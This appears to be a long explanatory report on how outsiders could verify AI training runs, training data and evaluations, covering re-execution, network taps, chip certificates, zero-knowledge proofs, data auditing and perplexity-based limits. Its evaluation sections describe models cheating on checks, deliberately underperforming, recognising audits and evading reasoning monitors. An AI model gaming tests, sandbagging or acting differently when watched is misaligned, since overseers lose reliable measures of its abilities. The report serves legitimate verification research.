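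Fabricated runs were harder to detect. When the developer skipped the last 10 percent of the training and invented the records, the system accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs, depending on the type of model. The sampling formula predicts about 35 percent for ten checks. With 30 percent missing, the system accepted 2 to 4 percent, and with half missing it accepted none. The statistics were little better than chance at separating fabricated runs from honest ones. Tests that take little compute can therefore reveal changes that affect the statistics, but a developer who invents the statistics can report normal-looking values.

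The spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds, but most of the computation is in the verifier's reference run, which would be infeasible for a frontier model. Because of rounding, the tolerance for image models sometimes had to be so loose that a repeated segment could pass even if it missed the claimed result by 84 percent of the distance the weights had moved.

All three systems are far below frontier scale. Liu and Sharma trained their largest model on two chips, whereas Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384. None of the three was tested on reinforcement learning, for which the verifier would also have to check how the developer produced and graded the model's attempts.

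### Recording network traffic

In ordinary re-execution, the verifier works from records that the developer has written. *A system overview* proposes collecting evidence from the network instead. Devices called taps copy all the data entering and leaving a group of servers and send the verifier fingerprints of it, while the data stays with the developer. The verifier later selects some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to feed the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside its own data center. Computers from at least three parties repeat the computation there, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

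Unlike a developer's own records, the taps fingerprint all traffic, declared or not, so the developer has to account for everything that crosses the boundary.

Both sides rely on simple optical parts, which they can inspect under a microscope, and on guards, cameras and shielding to stop data from bypassing the taps, so neither has to trust the other's chips. They also need an agreed way to investigate mismatches, because a false declaration, a software fault and a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can all look the same at first.

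Training is harder to monitor with taps than inference is. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little with the outside except requests and answers. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results with each other, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest internal links. Engineers are still working out whether sampling those links is practical.

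The author wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use similar taps. But the design is a working draft, and major parts are still unbuilt. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need a way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed work.

### Certificates signed by the chips

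Chips could also produce signed records of what they ran. When a chip starts, a security feature called secure boot allows only approved basic software to load. That software then records fingerprints of the code, data and weights, and signs them with a secret key stored in the chip. The verifier only has to check the signatures, which takes so little computation that it can check every segment and would find a single false one as easily as a thousand.

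However, the verifier has to trust the chip. Anyone who extracts its key can sign false certificates, and a hidden design flaw could have the same effect. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security issue in a related scheme, in which chips certify their location. They also warn that the security features on existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

Baker and colleagues consider the hardest case, in which the verifier trusts neither the chip's designer nor its manufacturer. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scan them with electron microscopes, and compare the circuits with the published design. They would also have to confirm that the design contains no back door. *A system overview* is much more pessimistic. It cites researchers who built a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change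 that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. It recommends that the field give much lower priority to chips that both rivals trust.

Scale is less of a problem here than for the other methods, because the certificates come from the same chips that do the training. Time is the bigger obstacle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that developing custom chips secure enough for verification and installing them across whole clusters will take six to ten years. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure processor, attached to existing chips, could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing.

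### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. For training, the developer would prove that the committed code and data turned one set of weights into the next. The verifier would not need access to the weights or a trusted data center for repeating the work. It would have to trust only the mathematics and a public checking program.

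Such proofs are hard to use because they require so much computation. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that they would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000, so a cluster would need 57 years to prove one hour of its own training. The most advanced fine-tuning proof system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step for a 13-billion-parameter model. It also proves a simplified version of the arithmetic instead of the calculation that the chips performed.

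Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only small random samples of the computation. During training, the chips would fingerprint intermediate results from every layer. An auditor would later pick a step and some of the numbers in it, and the developer would prove that those numbers follow from the committed inputs. If 1 percent of the step's numbers were wrong, a random check of 4,605 would miss the error with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰. But the auditor could still miss a single false segment by picking the wrong step.

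The proofs could also include a running total of the compute used, so a developer that had committed to a limit couldn't produce a valid proof after exceeding it. But the proofs alone can't establish that the fingerprints came from the real training run. The design therefore relies on trusted hardware, either network taps owned by the auditor or, as a weaker substitute, network cards with signed software.

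Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the preparations would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable. They think a proof of concept suitable for deployment is possible in about 36 months. These are projections for a system that nobody has built, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. Presumably they mean in the chips' own arithmetic, since the fine-tuning system also proves a backward pass. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, as several of the largest do.

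The proof would show that the committed data produced the model without revealing what that data contains. As part of the proof, the developer could run an agreed test on a sample of the data, but the verifier would first have to know what to test for.

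## Auditing the training data

After re-execution has confirmed that the declared data produced the model, the verifier still has to find out what the data contains, because some rules ban particular material and the contents may reveal what the developer was training the model to do. The data is too large for anyone to read in full. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, puts that model's pre-training data at 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 100,000 years.

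### Four ways to examine a data set

Baker and colleagues describe four methods for auditing data. They regard these methods as support for other checks, since none can verify a run by itself.

The simplest audit counts how often each token appears. Most training data consists of text, code and images, and each type has typical token frequencies. If 1 percent of a collection declared as English prose were genetic sequences, long strings of A, C, G and T would be far too common. Counting needs little computation and catches large amounts of the wrong type of data. It misses differences in meaning, because exercises in repairing a web shop and a training program use much the same words. Unusual languages and new kinds of data can also cause false alarms.

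The verifier can also trace data to its origin. For each item in a random sample, the developer must point to its place in a public data set, name an outside supplier who confirms having provided it, or hand over the program that generated it. This catches material that the developer can't account for. But someone may have tampered with a public data set or compromised a supplier. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public data sets so old that waiting to use a tampered one would be impractically slow, though this would rule out newer public data. Even a genuine origin reveals little about a run's purpose, since almost any developer can use the same public code.

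A verifier can measure how familiar the data is by using a reference model trained earlier on known material. The verifier calculates this model's loss on each document, and a high loss means that the document differs from the material the model learned from. The verifier has to look at the least predictable documents individually, because they may barely change the average loss. If 1 percent of the text has a loss of 5 and the rest a loss of 2, the average is only 2.03. This check can reveal encoded text or an undeclared type of data even if the verifier does not know what to look for. It misses dangerous material clearly explained in ordinary prose, which is about as predictable as any other clear explanation.

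To judge meaning, the verifier can have a capable AI model read the documents. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested this on customers' fine-tuning jobs. An AI agent examined the data and the original model, then questioned the fine-tuned model based on what it found in the data. It detected 50 percent of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a job is harmful by 50, but the absence of an alarm only halves them. An agent that could inspect only the data would presumably do worse. The paper also warns that attackers may find new ways to evade detection.

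Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a capable model to read in full, but pre-training sets usually aren't. Reading takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For a data set of 10 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters would need 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 20 percent. It therefore makes sense to screen the data in stages, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does when it uses rules and then trained classifiers to find documents related to biological threats.

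### What a random sample can find

A random sample gives a good measure of a data set's main contents. If 1 percent of the documents concern AI research, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, whether the set has a million documents or 10 billion. That is precise enough to distinguish a run with 1 percent of such material from one with 5 percent, and the difference would be evidence about the developer's aim.

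Sampling is much worse at finding rare documents. Suppose 250 of 10 billion documents matter. By the same formula as for re-executed segments, a sample of one million has about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of them. To reach 95 percent, the verifier would have to examine about 120 million documents, which would take human reviewers roughly 1,000 working years at a minute each. So few documents can matter even in a larger dataset, because the number needed to change a model's behaviour hardly grows with the size of the model and its data, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). If the 250 documents were among 100 billion, the same sample of one million would have a 0.25 percent chance of including any of them.

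Software can read every document, but it would raise many false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless documents would flag 10 million of them, or 40,000 for each document that matters. A more capable model could then read the flagged documents. If it had the same false-alarm rate and made unrelated mistakes, about 10,000 harmless documents would remain, which one reviewer could read in a month. If each stage caught 90 percent of the documents that matter, about 200 of the 250 would reach the reviewer. In practice, the two models may well wrongly flag the same documents, which would leave more false alarms. The search can also work only if the verifier knows what kind of document to look for.

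Knowing where to look helps more than taking a larger sample. If the verifier suspects a supplier that provided 10 million documents, and all 250 documents it is looking for came from that supplier, a sample of one million of the supplier's documents will almost certainly include some of them.

### Data that reveals less about the aim

When developers trained models only on human-written text, the data set was a fairly complete record of what a model could learn from. Newer models also learn from text that other models wrote and from their own attempts at tasks.

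Moonshot trained its K2 model partly on many synthetic examples of AI agents at work. A verifier tracing synthetic data needs the program that generated it, including the model and the instructions given to that model. The instructions may reveal more about the developer's aim than the data does. For example, a million solved programming exercises look like material for a programming assistant, but the developer may have a different aim if the instructions asked for exercises in designing AI experiments.

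If a developer trains on the outputs of another company's model, a sample of the text may not show which model wrote it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article supports this with K3's results on hacking tests, which are only indirect evidence. Anthropic's records of who requested which outputs would probably be stronger evidence than the test scores or the text.

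Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to audit. Each task consists of instructions, an environment (the software in which the model works) and a grader that scores the result. The model writes the text it learns from during the run, and what it learns from that text depends on the scores. For example, if a task involves a program with a security flaw, and the grader gives 1 point for repairing the flaw and 0 for exploiting it, the model learns to repair it. If the scores are reversed, the model learns to exploit the flaw from the same instructions, the same software and even the same attempts, so a list of tasks would look identical in both cases.

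An auditor therefore has to read the grader's code and run it on sample attempts. If the developer has kept the model's attempts and their scores, comparing high-scoring attempts with low-scoring ones is probably the most direct way to see what the training rewarded. Because developers typically discard attempts, an agreement would have to require them to keep a random sample. Some graders are AI models, and reading their code reveals little about how they score. Checking every grader is also a lot of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, which could mean hundreds of graders.

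### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot published a rare comparison between versions of a model trained with and without one kind of data. It was preparing to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had made by giving K3 much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

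The company removed this security material from both stages but kept general coding tasks. In its test, the model receives a program's source code, a compiled copy and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released version therefore kept about five-sixths of the other version's improvement over K3.

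An auditor who saw no cyberattack material in the list of data might have badly underestimated the model's hacking ability. Security tasks in the original list might also have led an auditor to conclude that Moonshot wanted a hacking model, which the company says it did not. Ordinary coding data probably teaches hacking too, because finding a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

The comparison doesn't show that removing data never works. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and a harder test might have revealed a larger gap. K3.1 Pro also started from K3's weights, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security. Removing data from the start may work better, especially for abilities that depend on specific facts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models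 with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced ability in the filtered subject more for larger models.

But later training can restore what filtering removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a developer could add the missing content back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, though this would still be expensive for an outsider. The protein study also cites work on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Fine-tuning it on virus genomes that its developers had left out improved some of its risky abilities. A clean pre-training set is therefore weak evidence that a finished model lacks an ability. The verifier needs the data from every later stage, including stages too small to stand out in compute accounting, and should test the ability directly.

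### What developers have to publish

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems publicly available in the state to publish a summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary must cover the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues. It must also disclose any copyrighted material, personal information, licensed or purchased data, and synthetic data. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to Hattingh's commentary on the law.

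The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In its July 2025 template for the summary, the European Commission asks them to name the large public data sets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Developers must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation.

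An auditor might learn from a public summary that a model's data included web text, licensed code and synthetic exercises. This description would fit the product model, the safety experiment and the research model in the earlier example equally well. The auditor couldn't work out what share of the data concerned AI research or why the developer generated the exercises. The summary is more useful as a public statement that inspectors can check. If they find synthetic data that the developer denied using, they have reason to doubt the developer's other statements. The Californian law applies to publicly available systems, so a model that only the company's own researchers use would need no summary.

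A company that considers even a summary of its training data too revealing is unlikely to give an auditor the data itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Californian law in December 2025, arguing that data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, but Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* notes that the ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The appeals court was expected to rule later in 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

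### Inspecting data without taking a copy

The verifier can test the data without having its own copy. Baker and colleagues propose running the tests on a small cluster that both sides trust, or on chips with Confidential Computing, a set of security features that protect data while the chip processes it. The cluster could stand in a sealed room like the one proposed for re-execution. Only the results of agreed tests would leave the cluster, such as a finding that between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of the sampled text concerns AI research.

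The room must also keep the weights of the verifier's inspecting model from the developer. A developer that obtained them could find out in advance what the model overlooks.

Releasing only brief results makes mistakes hard to resolve. When the inspecting model flags a document, someone has to decide whether the flag was right, which usually means reading the document. Reviewers could do this inside the room and see only flagged documents, with names removed. These limits would also protect people whose chatbot conversations became training data. Under European privacy law, however, scanning personal data counts as processing it even if no person reads the result, so the audit would need its own legal basis.

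Baker and colleagues also suggest storing a developer's programs securely so that verifiers can analyse them again when methods improve, which could deter violations that take a long time to carry out. Training data could be stored for the same purpose. The developer could keep it, because the verifier could detect any later change using the fingerprints the developer had already handed over. But privacy law often lets people demand that a company delete their data. The fingerprint of a deleted document can stay in the record, so the verifier can still check the rest, but no later analysis can recover its contents. The two sides would have to agree on how many missing documents are acceptable, and even a few hundred could matter.

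## Auditing the evaluations

Moonshot's experiment showed that a list of training data is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so the verifier also has to test the model. An evaluation gives a model tasks and scores the results, and an evaluation audit checks whether anyone should rely on the score. The auditor has to establish that the tested model was the declared one, that the testers ran the test properly, and that the score measures the ability the rule covers.

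### Was it the declared model?

An outside tester usually queries a model over the internet, and nothing in the answers identifies the weights that produced them. The developer could answer the tester with a weak model and give its own staff a strong one. Paying customers have the same problem, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Customers can't rerun a large model themselves, and existing cryptographic proofs require a prohibitive amount of extra computation.

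In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes how it works. The developer first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each reply, the developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights generated it, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

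Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

That is fast enough for many audits. A test with 10,000 requests of this length would occupy one H100 for about 26 hours. A 24-thread computer could check the proofs in under three hours if each thread worked on a different proof. Reasoning models write much longer answers, though. At the same speed and 50,000 tokens per request, the test would occupy one H100 for 53 days.

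Proving every reply to customers would take far too much computation. FlashProve's overhead per chip was about 72-fold compared with ordinary software running the same model, and 94-fold at the heaviest load tested. A verifier could instead demand proofs for one reply in a thousand, chosen after the replies had gone out. With a 72-fold overhead, that would add about 7 percent to the chip time. FlashProve also works only with integer arithmetic, whereas commercial services normally run models in floating-point formats. A developer would have to serve customers the integer version, or the proofs would apply to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

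The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A valid proof links a reply to a commitment, but the verifier still has to link that commitment to the declared run. Re-execution could do this if the developer shows that the run's last checkpoint contains the committed weights. Cryptographic proof of the training itself is much further off.

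*TOPLOC* proposes a method that requires less computation, in which software records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it writes. Another provider can later check these fingerprints with a fraction of the computation used to generate the text. That provider needs the model's weights, so rivals would have to run the check in a sealed room.

### Did the test bring out what the model can do?

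A model that solves a task without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked in the wrong way. Rules that limit what models can do depend on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

Weak elicitation means that the tester didn't get the model's best work. The tester may have left out tools, set too short a time limit, or left safeguards switched on so that the model refused to try. The number of attempts matters too. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If users can recognise a correct answer, the 97 percent figure is a better guide to what they can achieve.

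Published scores often mix different conditions. In December 2026, Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The difference in configuration could easily explain this one-point gap.

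A model can also score too high by cheating. The security startup Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, while several other companies' models did so in 10 percent or more, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Those scenarios were built around opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tests. But an auditor who sees only the final scores can't tell which successes were genuine, so auditors should ask for the full record of what the model did.

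Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. A developer whose model would exceed a capability limit has a reason to make it look weak, and a model might also hold back on its own. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks that faking a low ECI score would hurt a developer. The developer would have to either make the product worse, which drives customers away, or lie about the result, which auditors are more likely to discover. This argument is persuasive for a model on sale, but much less so for one that only the company's own researchers use, because no customer would notice a poor score.

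For a public model, the verifier can send test questions through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with everyday requests, and compare the results with the official test results. For an internal model, it could briefly train the model further on solved examples. A large jump in the score after a few hundred examples would suggest that the model already had the ability, although a small jump wouldn't prove that the ability was absent.

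**Awareness of being tested** can distort results even if nobody intends to cheat. An alignment audit tests how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it obeys a restriction. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic audited this way, the strongest, Fable 5.2, also had the highest score for awareness of being evaluated, according to 机器之心. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model took the test for real work. But a model may suspect a test without being sure, and if it were equally suspicious in real use, it would have no basis for behaving differently there.

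OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that comparing two models is safer for a verifier than checking one model against a fixed limit. However, the study concerned behaviour rather than ability, and OpenAI was testing its own models with no reason to hide anything. A model that holds back an ability may not follow the same pattern.

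OpenAI also finds that newer models get better at spotting made-up data and artificial obstacles, so they may recognize a test as fake even if earlier models did not. An audit agreement that names particular tests would therefore have to let the verifier replace them.

### Does the score measure the ability in question?

A score can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the ability that a rule is meant to limit. MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020, lost its value as a test as scores rose. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent, and companies then stopped reporting the result. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so Understanding AI puts the highest score possible without cheating at roughly 93 percent. A score of 97 percent would have been good reason for auditors to check whether the model's training data contained the answer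 key.

Harder tests also have a ceiling on what they can measure. According to Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. A result like that can show that a model exceeds a 10-hour limit, but not that it stays below a 20-hour limit.

Combining tests helps with saturation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and tests on a single scale, using a formula of this kind:

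expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each test has a slope and a difficulty, and each model has an ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 1, it should score 73 percent if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent if it is two units above. We can then place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

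Epoch AI cautions that ECI scores are useful only for comparing models. When the index launched, five extra points roughly matched a doubling of the task length that METR measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* is more sceptical and compares the index to IQ, where the distances between scores depend on the statistical model's assumptions. It also argues that two measures may both show progress speeding up because they share a flaw, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

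If a limit applies to AI that improves AI, even a perfect general index would measure that ability only indirectly. Two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how well they design experiments, so the verifier would need to test that work specifically.

### Comparing ability with declared compute

Test scores can also help check a declaration about something else. If a developer declares a small run and the model turns out to be far stronger than other models of that size, the developer ought to explain why. Epoch AI uses statistics on frontier models to estimate how much of their improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. A verifier could use the same sort of estimate to predict a score:

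predicted score = a + b × log₁₀(training FLOP) + c × years since a reference date

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, that a year of better methods also adds 10, and that honest models' scores are normally distributed around the prediction with a standard deviation of 6 points. A developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model scores 12 points above the prediction. Only about one honest model in forty would score that high. The result would fit a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold, but it would fit equally well if the developer's methods were 14 months ahead of everyone else's. A developer that used twice the declared compute would gain only 3 points, too few to stand out from the usual error.

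Real differences between companies weaken the signal further. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he can't see their data. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks that as research gets more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Compute would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of the final run would predict very little.

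Learning from stronger models has a similar effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Following closely includes distillation, copying proven methods, buying the same training tasks, and theft. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so seven months of progress is about 8 points. A developer that used no undeclared compute might therefore still produce a surprisingly strong model by drawing on another company's work.

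Post-training can add even more. On Anthropic's index, o1 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4o, though it probably used less than 10 percent more compute. With the invented formula, that increase in compute would add only 0.4 points.

A model can also perform worse than its training compute predicts. GPT-4.5 was very large, yet Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A weak result for a large declared run could come from disappointing training, poor elicitation, or compute that went into a different model.

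The comparison is more useful within one company, where the verifier already knows how efficient the earlier runs were. If a new model does much better than those runs would suggest, the developer may attribute the improvement to a new method. It can support that explanation by training two small models, one with the old method and one with the new. A large improvement would make the explanation credible, although methods don't always work as well at a larger scale.

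### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity avoids some of the trouble with test questions, because it needs only text and a pre-trained model. It is another way of writing the pre-training loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, then 0.25, then 1. The three values of −log p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0. Their average, the loss, is 0.69, so the perplexity is 2. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

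In November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5, using a part of its codebase held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity (the same as the loss) of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had one of about 0.91. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's proposal that open mathematical problems began to be solved one after another once the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become more aware of tests and harder to audit.

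Pachocki's main reason for basing limits on perplexity is that a fall in perplexity may warn of abilities that benchmarks miss because nobody thought to test for them. Before crossing a limit, developers might, for example, have to find a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

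The first limit might soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer pace, or 17 months at the older one.

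The measurement is practical for a verifier because it requires no tools or clever prompts, and the developer can take it from checkpoints during pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins. The verifier would need secret test text, since a model that had seen the text in training would predict it too well. The verifier could check the committed training data for that text.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because each company may use a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, and the values of −log p add up to 200 for each. If one tokenizer makes 250 tokens and the other makes 200, the losses are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.2 for both. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a measure of this kind when he published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's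 MAI-2 Base. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with permission, the same test text, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies among the measure's weaknesses, along with the fact that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model:

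loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's avoidable error

If the unpredictable part of OpenAI's text were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable error. If the unpredictable part were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13 percent. Lowering the limit by the same amount could therefore allow very different gains in ability.

The largest gap is everything that happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's chart, though they are almost three years apart. If the chart is right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He also mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could hide some progress in pre-training. Even so, the measure barely reflects the enormous difference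 in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These are some of the company's figures, as 机器之心 gives them, from the oldest model to the newest:

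| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shape of this curve, but not its height, with OpenAI's, because each company uses its own data and units.

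Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The Sonnet models gained more than 10 points with no change in loss. Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than the internal model from August but also scores higher, so a limit of 0.24 would have stopped the internal model, which is the weaker of the two. Over longer periods, lower loss goes with higher scores, which supports Pachocki's view that loss is worth tracking, but it is too coarse to rank models that are close together.

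His second objection is that **developers could make the loss look worse with almost no downside to themselves**. Several ordinary training choices raise it without weakening the finished model, and neither customers nor staff value a low loss for its own sake. A company wouldn't have to cheat on purpose, because under a limit it would stop choosing the methods that lower the loss. A verifier should therefore treat a low loss on secret text as good evidence of a strong pre-trained model, but a high loss as poor evidence of a weak one.

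The third objection is about safety. Kaplan expects that **a limit on pre-training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning** on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He supports this with automated alignment audits of four models that went through post-training together. On the audits' misalignment score, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

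Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 may also have scored well partly because it recognised the audit. On the other side, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has shown which risk is larger.

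He would keep loss as an early warning and add general ability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. These additions cover more of what matters, but they bring back the problems of elicitation and test awareness that perplexity largely avoids.

### Models that outsiders never test

Evaluations need a model to test, so they can't prevent or detect the start of a training run. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced at the end of November that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. No evaluation could verify that promise, because there should be nothing to evaluate during those weeks. Testing checkpoints can reveal problems partway through a run, though early checkpoints may show little of what the finished model will be able to do.

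Public release comes later still. Anthropic's internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers got only later, so anyone testing only public models would have learned of that progress late. The internal model from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic's pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule this out. METR could include the internal models because Anthropic gave it their benchmark scores, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

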